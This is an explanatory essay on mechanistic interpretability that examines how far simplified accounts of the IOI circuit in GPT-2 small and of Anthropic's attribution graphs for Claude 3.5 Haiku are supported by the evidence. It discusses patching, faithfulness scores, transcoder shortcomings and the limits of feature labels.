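# Narrative compression and overclaiming in mechanistic explanations of AI models

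## What a mechanistic explanation is and how it is tested

A mechanistic explanation is an account of which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour, and by what steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, look for such explanations of neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of parts and activities that together bring about some phenomenon, such as the firing of a neuron. AI developers and safety researchers want mechanistic explanations largely because someone who knows the mechanism also knows where to intervene.

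A well-known mechanistic explanation concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation that fits in one sentence: the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. A good deal of experimental work supports this causal explanation, but that work concerned 26 of the model's many components, on sentences from 15 templates. Judging how much of what happens inside GPT-2 small the explanation describes requires some vocabulary and a look at the experiments.

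### The model as a graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it.

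Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small, 144 in all) move information between positions. A head compares a "query" at its own position with "keys" at that position and earlier ones, gives the most weight to the best matches, and copies some function of the information there to its own position. Researchers say that the head "attends to" those positions. The MLP is a small neural network that works on one position at a time. The activations of a head or MLP are the numbers it outputs on a given input.

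Later parts of a model take the outputs of earlier parts as input, so one can draw the model as a graph. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use attention heads and MLPs as the nodes and draw an edge wherever one node's output is part of another's input. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that its proposers claim carries out a particular behaviour. They need evidence for this claim, because anyone can pick a subset.

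Researchers first have to turn a behaviour into something they can measure, using a dataset and a metric. For the Mary-and-John task, called indirect object identification (IOI), Wang and colleagues filled their templates with random names, places and objects. Their main metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 examples it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name over the repeated one. The model ranked the correct name higher in 99.3% of the examples.

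The metric limits what any later explanation can cover. GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, so about half went to other tokens. A circuit that accounts for the logit difference explains why Mary gets a higher logit than John, but not necessarily why the model predicts a name at that point at all.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and seeing what happens to the output. The removal can take several forms: setting the component's activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. Activation patching is the general technique of copying an activation from one run of the model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) reduces the basic experiment to two prompts and three forward passes, a forward pass being one run of the model on one input. For a single attention head, call it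 H, it goes like this:

1. Run the clean prompt, in which John gives the drink, and store H's output. Suppose the logits are 15 for Mary and 12 for John, a difference of +3.0.
2. Run a corrupted prompt, identical except that Mary gives the drink. The right answer is now John. Suppose that Mary minus John comes to −3.0.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but overwrite H's output with the value stored from the other run, and let the later layers compute as usual.

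The table gives invented results for H, with two plain ablations for comparison.

| Run | Prompt | H's output | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John gives | its own | +3.0 |
| Corrupted | Mary gives | its own | −3.0 |
| Zero ablation | John gives | zeros | +0.9 |
| Mean ablation | John gives | average over many prompts | +2.1 |
| Patch, corrupted into clean | John gives | value from the corrupted run | +1.8 |
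| Patch, clean into corrupted | Mary gives | value from the clean run | +1.2 |

The clean and corrupted runs differ by 6.0. Copying head H's clean output into the corrupted run closes 4.2 of that gap, or 70%. Copying its corrupted output into the clean run shifts the result by only 1.2, or 20%. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why the two directions can give different results. Denoising, the clean-into-corrupted patch, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, the reverse patch, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. If H and another head can each do the job alone, denoising H has a large effect and noising it has little, because the other head still works. If the model needs both heads, the pattern reverses.

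In their toy example, one head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a later neuron turns the pair into "Prize". When the corrupted prompts consist of random English words, denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron acts after the head has copied "Nobel". An analyst who ran only that experiment would report a mechanism with one part.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. In the pair above, only the giver changes, while the names and their positions stay fixed, so patching misses parts of the model that treat both prompts alike, even if the model relies on them heavily. The gap between zero and mean ablation in the table can arise when later layers depend on a component's typical output, which zero ablation removes but mean ablation preserves. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that small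 choices of metric or method can yield very different but equally plausible attributions.

### Features

Heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and individual neurons are often no better, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. Williams and colleagues summarise a common hypothesis that models fit more concepts into a layer than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, nearly at right angles to the others. A feature is such a direction, or a learned unit meant to capture one, and it often has a human-readable label.

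Researchers look for features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding the activation and the number of active features, and in practice some error always remains. A transcoder works similarly but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP when researchers trace influence between features to build attribution graphs. The IOI work predates these methods and uses whole attention heads rather than features.

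### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. To separate a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads, they used a refinement called path patching, in which the replacement activation reaches only chosen downstream components. They found that a few late heads act directly on the logits, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on towards the input. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes. To their knowledge, this was the largest end-to-end attempt of its kind at the time.

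| Class | Heads | Role in the published account |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Notice that a name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
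| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy names when the Name Movers are missing |

The usual short explanation needs only the Duplicate Token, S-Inhibition and Name Mover classes, which together make up ten of the 26 heads.

Some of those roles have solid support. When the researchers fed name tokens through a Name Mover's weights, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching all four S-Inhibition heads made the Name Movers attend more to the repeated name. Other roles have less evidence, and the researchers list checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction heads that they skipped for lack of time.

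The same paper also reported several results that fit the short story badly. The most surprising was that ablating all three Name Movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, when the behaviour should collapse if these heads deliver the answer. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers put the eight strongest in the Backup class. Only four of the eight closely resemble Name Movers, and one of the others mostly copies the wrong name. The researchers guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network.

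Four years later, that part of the account is still being revised. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied a component's signal gradually, whereas earlier researchers had deleted it. They found that many downstream components respond linearly, with the same slope as in the intact model. Seven of the ten IOI circuit heads that their intervention could reach followed this pattern, and all seven opposed the signal before any ablation. On this reading, deletion releases an existing opposition, and the word "backup", which suggests a part on standby, misdescribes the mechanism. Their main experiments used a different task (true-or-false judgements), so the evidence for IOI is only suggestive.

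The Negative Name Movers are also awkward because they lower the logit of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge to avoid a high loss when it is wrong, but did not test this.

The S-Inhibition heads also send two signals rather than a single instruction to ignore John. One signal carries which name occurred twice, and the other carries where in the sentence it first occurred. When the researchers flipped each signal separately, a weighted sum of the two fitted the resulting logit differences well. The weight was 2.31 on position and 0.99 on the name, so most of the heads' effect comes from the position signal.

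The account also leaves out the MLPs. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on them in the main experiments, so the 26-head circuit always runs with every MLP switched on. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer in a side experiment, the model could no longer do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The paper proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, which later researchers have used widely. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the circuit's, measured under mean ablation, which replaces the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. Wang and colleagues computed these averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the information about which name appears twice.

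**Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit, run with the rest of the model ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Here, a smaller gap between F(M) and F(C) means greater faithfulness. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires that the circuit contain everything the model uses for the task. If a model has two identical sub-circuits in parallel, a circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful but incomplete. The test for completeness removes a set of heads K from both the circuit and the model and compares them again. The score |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K. It was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets for which it was as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. This 87% measures a failure of completeness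 and is unrelated to the earlier 87%.

**Minimality** requires every component to contribute. For each head, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing the head after removing K noticeably changes the score. All 26 heads passed, though for some the change was barely above 1% of the original score.

The same paper shows that a circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of about 0.1, at least as good as the full circuit's, but was much easier to prove incomplete. The IOI circuit later failed three strict statistical tests run by Shi and colleagues, who could also remove about 20% of its edges with little loss of faithfulness.

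Averages also hide individual cases. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the 884 out of 100,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. Under mean ablation, the published circuit scored 0.956 on their version of faithfulness, where 1 is a perfect match. It agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those the model gets wrong. The circuit holds up fairly well as an account of how the model succeeds at the task, but not as an account of its overall behavior, because it misses most of the errors.

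Two different procedures can give the same answers, so even full agreement on outputs would not show that an explanation describes the procedure the model uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish matching a model's outputs from matching its intermediate steps, which a mechanistic explanation is supposed to get right.

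### Simplifying and overclaiming

Reducing 26 heads and a long list of caveats to "find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other" is an example of narrative compression, which means turning a detailed experimental result into a short causal story that leaves out detail, exceptions and uncertainty. This is not wrong in itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard explanation as a kind of compression that helps people understand, unlike a zip file, which is shorter than the original but teaches a reader little. Williams and colleagues add that a complex system has no single correct level of description, and that researchers should judge a description by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

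By that standard the IOI story has at least one success, since a one-sentence account led to a correct prediction. If the model works by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it choose the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit, and that the S-Inhibition heads respond to the extra "Mary" in a way their analysis does not cover.

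Overclaiming means stating more than the evidence supports, for example in scope, certainty, uniqueness or causal role. A rough way to distinguish it from narrative compression is to put the missing details back and see whether the sentence is still true. "On these templates, a few groups of heads account for most of GPT-2 small's preference for Mary over John" passes this test. "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by removing duplicate names" is doubtful, since it omits the templates and the MLPs and implies that the model has no other route to the answer.

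Retellings of the IOI result range from defensible shorthand to overclaiming. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes the S-Inhibition heads as responsible for suppressing the wrong answer. This is defensible as shorthand for their net effect, but a reader who took it literally would look for heads that lower John's logit. In the original account, these heads redirect the attention of other heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview, goes further and credits researchers with a causal description of "the full circuit", but Wang and colleagues claimed a circuit that completes "the bulk of this task" and reported that it failed their hardest test of completeness.

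## How a model's computation becomes a simple diagram

Wang and colleagues built the IOI circuit out of whole attention heads and tested it on averages over many prompts. In March 2025 Anthropic published a finer-grained method called circuit tracing, which explains one output on one prompt with a diagram made of features instead of heads. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

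Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". One explanation is that the model gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Another is that similar sentences appeared in its training data and it memorised the answer, with no Texas step. Both explanations predict the same output, so choosing between them requires evidence from inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model does use the two-step route. They reached this conclusion through a series of reductions, each of which left something out.

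### Choosing the prompt

A researcher begins with a general question, such as whether a model reasons in several steps, and picks one prompt and one output token to represent it. The resulting graph describes only that prompt. The graph for Dallas and Austin doesn't cover Oakland and Sacramento, for example, so the researchers had to build a second one. Ameisen and colleagues say that units and connections would ideally be valid everywhere, but that their graphs are valid only locally.

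Lindsey and colleagues also describe their published examples as success cases and a biased sample, and they estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Readers therefore cannot use the case studies to estimate how often a clear mechanism exists. Even within a single case study, the rate can be hard to interpret. When the researchers looked for signs that the model plans rhymes in advance, they found features for the planned word in about half of the poems. For the other half, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or the method had missed the relevant features.

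### Swapping the MLPs for a cross-layer transcoder

The next step replaces the hard-to-read neurons in the model's MLPs. Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a large set of features that together imitate all the MLPs at once. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. In symbols, for layer ℓ:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

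ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and E(ℓ) is a matrix of learned weights that turns it into feature activations, a(ℓ). JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The matrix D(1→ℓ) holds the weights that map features at layer 1 to their contributions to the MLP output at layer ℓ, and the other D matrices do the same for features at other layers. The sum of these contributions, ŷ(ℓ), is the transcoder's estimate of the true MLP output, y(ℓ). As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both the number of active features and the error, which here is summed over all layers.

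The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the largest transcoder had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. The features reconstruct the MLPs' outputs imperfectly, and the errors add up because each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers before it. Ameisen and colleagues checked how often the 18-layer model and its replacement ranked the same next token first. With the largest transcoder, the two agreed on 50% of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded very easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

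### Error nodes and frozen attention

A substitute that often predicts a different token is a poor guide to why the original predicted "Austin". The researchers therefore build a corrected version, called the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate at every layer and position, then add these differences to the transcoder's estimates as constants. They also copy the attention patterns (how strongly each head attends to each position) and certain scaling factors from the original run and hold them fixed.

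With these corrections, the local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and logits on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the explanation, because the researchers added the missing differences. A badly trained transcoder would match just as well but need larger corrections. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node, which influences other nodes but has no inputs or interpretation and may hide parts of the mechanism.

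Holding attention fixed also leaves out why the heads attended where they did, although the graph still shows what information moves from one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which this omission matters little, but they report many cases in which it makes the graphs "essentially useless" and describe two of them.

The first is a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Models complete such text with induction heads, which attend to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" earlier. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for the earlier "Sally" connect directly to the output "Sally", but the graph doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

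The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, which the model correctly answers with "B", for 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature that responds to tokens following "(B)", but it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model identified 1945 as correct. Through further work outside the graph, the researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They describe the rest of their account as conjecture.

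Indirect object identification (IOI) would probably be a third case. The S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Mover heads attend, so a graph with frozen attention would connect "Mary" in the prompt to "Mary" in the output but omit why the model chose "Mary" over "John".

### The attribution graph and its scores

Software computes the attribution graph from the local replacement model. The nodes are the tokens of the prompt, every active feature at every position, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The weight of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the strength of the connection between them. Because the researchers have frozen nearly everything that could make the relationship nonlinear, the total input to a feature is exactly the sum of the weights of its incoming edges. They can therefore calculate what share of the input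 to "Texas" came from "Dallas".

Inactive features do not appear in the diagram, even when their inactivity explains the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not show this suppression. The researchers found it by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

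Two scores, each ranging from 0 to 1, measure how much of a graph's influence comes from readable nodes and how much from errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines both clearly.

**Completeness** is a local score. It is the average, across nodes, of the fraction of each node's incoming influence that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.

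**Replacement** is an end-to-end score. It is the fraction of influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the output through non-error nodes alone.

The difference between the completeness and replacement scores matters most in long chains. Suppose a token activates feature A, A activates feature B, and B raises the output. Suppose also that A, B and the output each get 80% of their input from the previous node in the chain and 20% from an error node. The graph's completeness score is then 0.80, but its replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

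Published scores vary. Zhuo and colleagues report average completeness of 0.90 and replacement of 0.62 for their best transcoder, on 100 prompts given to the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models, prompts and numbers of features all differ, so these figures cannot show which method is better.

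A high replacement score also doesn't mean that a person can read the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph using all of a model's original MLP neurons has a score of 1.0, however hard those neurons are to interpret. A score therefore means little without the number of nodes and some idea of how readable they are. Zhuo and colleagues also found that the transcoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features.

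### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output, direct and indirect. By default, it keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80% of that influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to balance detail against readability, and they call the choice arbitrary.

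The table shows the effect on one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The scores count pruned nodes as errors.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 removes more than three-quarters of them and lowers completeness by 0.17. Cutting it further to 27 lowers completeness by another 0.12. Each discarded node contributes little, but their contributions add up. Error nodes and discarded nodes together supply 13% of the weighted input in the 236-node graph and 42% in the 27-node graph.

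### Supernodes and the final diagram

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers do the final simplification by hand. They look at texts that activate each feature and give it a short label, which may be inaccurate. They then group features that seem to play the same role on the prompt into a "supernode". The "Texas" supernode, for instance, includes a feature that responds to law and government in Texas, although only the Texas part is relevant to the prompt.

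Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automated method produced all the groupings they needed, and they describe the process as inherently somewhat subjective. Lindsey and colleagues similarly call their diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". As one safeguard, they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the results of their interventions.

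In the Dallas diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "capital" leads to "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then promote "say Austin", which makes the model more likely to output "Austin". The boxes hide differences between the features inside them, and many features have no box. Some of the omitted features are dull but necessary, like those that detect that an addition prompt is about mathematics. Others suppress the answer, such as a late feature in the Dallas example that makes "Austin" less likely in contexts where it is the probable next word.

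Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these final diagrams account for, because they had left out necessary parts on purpose. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give a rough idea from a different model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, on almost the same prompt. Their graph contained 1,182 features. A handmade diagram for this prompt kept 21 of them, grouped into five supernodes. Its completeness score was 0.70 and its replacement score was 0.30, which means that less than a third of the end-to-end influence ran through the features in the diagram. An automatic procedure that kept 458 features in eight supernodes scored 0.83 and 0.53, but left about 22 times as many features to check.

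Multiplying such figures together would not give a valid estimate of how much of the original computation survives, because they measure different things on different prompts. The 50% agreement measures matching tokens for an 18-layer research model, the pruning table covers a single acronym, and the figures for the hand-made diagram come from Gemma. None of these figures describes the Dallas diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

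The final step reduces the diagram to a sentence, such as "the model first infers Texas, then names its capital". This is a defensible description of one route to the answer, but it omits another. Lindsey and colleagues also report direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features in the graph, and write that the two-step reasoning "coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning". A reader who took the sentence as the whole mechanism would wrongly conclude that the answer depends on Texas alone.

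### What the steering experiments confirm

The steps so far describe only the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues then ran experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They inhibited each supernode by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activation, and observed how the other supernodes and the output changed. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with words that were not capitals.

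They also suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features that they had found with the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Some of this agreement was bound to occur. The researchers choose a layer and fix all MLP outputs up to that layer at precomputed values that include the change to the features. Within that range, one feature's direct effect on another comes from the same weights that produced the edge in the graph. If attention is also fixed, as in Ameisen and colleagues' experiments, the graph's prediction is almost certain to come true. They explain that if A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A will weaken B "for free", and the real test is the effect on C and the output. The drop in "Texas" after inhibiting "Dallas" may therefore be partly automatic. The change in the model's answer is more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues also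 regard effects on the output as their most important evidence.

The swap is better evidence than the inhibitions because it predicts a specific new answer. Many kinds of damage could make "Austin" less likely, but few would produce "Sacramento". In Birardi and Paulo's data, for three of the four kinds of factual question, randomly chosen features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but hardly ever led to the intended new answer.

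Birardi and Paulo also let attention change freely during their swaps, which removes one source of automatic agreement. Across 2,450 pairs of US states, swapping their labelled supernodes changed Gemma's answer to the intended capital 72.8% of the time. The rate was 0.7% for random features from the same layers and 4.2% for the features with the most influence in the graph. On other topics, the success rate for supernodes ranged from 78% for book authors to 19% for painters.

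Those success rates count the best result for each pair, after the researchers tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features and searched for a strength that worked. The comparison with random features is fair because they had the same advantages. But some of the successful combinations included features for the capital itself, and amplifying "say Austin" can produce "Austin" without any Texas step. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the features have the effects their labels suggest, but weaker evidence for the order of the steps.

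Ameisen and colleagues had similar freedom. They typically changed whole supernodes at once, checked only the direction of the effect, and used the layer where the effect was largest. They often had to push features well below zero to change the output, and they suspect this is because the features capture only part of the underlying mechanism.

Lindsey and colleagues defend their case studies as existence proofs, which they define as "concrete evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts". Selecting prompts is not a serious problem for that purpose, since one genuine case of two-step reasoning shows that it can happen. The main evidence that this case is genuine is the swap to "Sacramento", which shows that something in the model uses the state to choose the capital on this prompt. We cannot tell from the swap how often the model reasons this way, or how much the two-step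 route contributes compared with the shortcut.

### Mechanistic faithfulness

Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a substitute model responds to internal changes as the original does, beyond giving the same outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) describes the concern that a transcoder may use a different mechanism from the part of the model it replaces.

Ameisen and colleagues made the same small internal change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the response drifted gradually, while its size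 could become very inaccurate. Larger transcoders did no better and sometimes did worse.

In another test, they removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on other features with the influence that the graph assigned. The result was more favourable, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Together, the tests support short links in a graph much more than long chains. They also give more support to claims about which features matter than to claims about how much they matter.

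#### When the transcoder skips a step

The cross-layer transcoder's design creates a more specific risk of skipping intermediate steps. Its sparsity penalty discourages activating features, but an active feature can write to later layers with little added penalty. The penalty may therefore be lower when an early feature writes the final answer directly than when a second feature activates for the intermediate step.

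*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, showed this happening in a toy network whose mechanism was known because the researchers had set its weights by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced every output perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. Its early features recognised combinations of inputs and wrote the final result directly, like entries in a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders, which imitate each MLP separately, recovered the second step.

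The evidence from real language models is less conclusive. The two kinds of transcoder gave different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B processed one passage of memorised text, a software licence. The per-layer transcoder suggested that general grammatical features worked alongside memorisation, while the cross-layer transcoder suggested memorisation alone. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so either explanation could be wrong. Zhuo and colleagues found a pattern consistent with the proposed incentive. Their transcoder activated 13.8 features per token in the third layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, which is easy to reconstruct, and fewer than one in the last.

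Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a mild form of the problem. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not. They consider the cross-layer graph's shorter paths easier for readers but acknowledge that the transcoder's causal structure differs from the model's. Shorter paths also leave fewer places for errors to enter, which tends to raise the replacement score. On one prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 for the cross-layer graph and 0.37 for the per-layer graph, although their completeness scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.78. A better replacement score may therefore partly reflect steps that the transcoder has skipped.

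In the Dallas example, this failure would hide a Texas step rather than invent one, so it gives little reason to doubt the "Texas" features. The direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" are more doubtful, since some of them could be longer paths that the transcoder has compressed.

#### A test on a known mechanism

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test on GPT-2 small, using a task whose mechanism Michael Hanna and colleagues had partly worked out in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna's team had found MLP neurons that, for any starting year, suppress earlier years and promote later ones.

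Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features. Its replacement model matched GPT-2 small's next token 59% of the time. The attribution graph quickly led to relevant features, without the laborious experiments of the original study, but it was messier than the known circuit. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, more like a stored answer than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th of 137, favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

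For several features, the texts that activated them most strongly also suggested a different role from the one measured on the task. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt and suggests that combining several prompts might have given a cleaner circuit. Even so, an analyst with only this graph could easily have described a collection of special cases and missed the general comparison.

#### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

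*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) points out that even if every edge in an attribution graph were accurate, nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph without access to the original model. In circuit tracing, for example, the attention patterns and error nodes come from running the original model on the prompt. A computational graph specifies how each node's value follows from its inputs, which is enough to calculate the output, whereas an attribution graph records only how strongly the nodes influenced one another on a given input. The Dallas graph can show that "Texas" contributed to "say Austin", but it does not contain the rule that determines how the model would respond to a different city.

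They also argue that transcoders can learn a different internal structure because their architecture differs from that of the model they replace. Their alternative splits the model's own weights into simple pieces and identifies which pieces matter for each input. To count as faithful, the account must still hold when any combination of the unimportant pieces is removed, including those chosen to do the most damage. This requirement is meant to rule out decompositions that just store a separate answer for each input.

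So far they have applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, where it only partly meets their standard. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the model's output probabilities shifted by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change. After 320 steps the shift was 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still have a drastic effect. The circuits they draw from these pieces are also attribution graphs, and for that reason they describe their explanations of the model's behaviour as incomplete.

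## What a label on a feature or neuron leaves out

The boxes in the Dallas diagram have names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Readers reason with these names and never see the activations, so any mismatch between a name and its feature carries over into the explanation of how the model reached "Austin".

### How researchers make and score labels

To label a feature or neuron, researchers usually run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which the feature or neuron is most active, look for a common theme and write it down. Since about 2023, a language model has often done the reading and writing, a practice known as automated interpretability. In the pipeline described in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reads five strongly activating passages per feature and a list of the output tokens that the feature most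 promotes and suppresses. The list is included because a phrase like "say Austin" describes some features better than any theme in their inputs.

Researchers then score the label by how well it predicts activations. In simulation scoring, a second language model reads only the label and estimates how active the unit will be on each token of new text. The closer the estimates are to the real activations, the higher the score. In detection scoring, the second model reads the label and a set of passages, and tries to pick out the ones that activate the unit. This takes less compute than simulation scoring.

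A good score shows that the label carries information about when the unit fires. It is weaker evidence that the unit matters to anything the model has learned, because Birardi and Paulo note that such scores can be similar for trained networks and networks with random weights.

### Four claims in one label

Someone who calls a feature "Texas" could mean any of the following:

- The feature fires on text about Texas.
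- It fires only on text about Texas.
- It fires whenever the text is about Texas.
- The model uses it to represent Texas.

The passages that activate the feature most strongly are direct evidence that it fires on text about Texas. They are weak evidence that it fires on nothing else, because passages that activate it less strongly may not resemble them. They are no evidence that it fires on every text about Texas, because they exclude any text on which it didn't fire. They also show only the feature's inputs, not how later layers use it.

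An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 passages are about Texas, and a feature fires on 220 of the 100,000.

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About Texas | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| About something else | 20 | 98,980 | 99,000 |
| Total | 220 | 99,780 | 100,000 |

The feature fires on 220 passages, and 200 of them concern Texas, so its precision as a Texas detector is 91%. It fires on 200 of the 1,000 Texas passages, so its recall is 20%. Anyone who read its top passages would keep seeing Texas and feel confident in the label.

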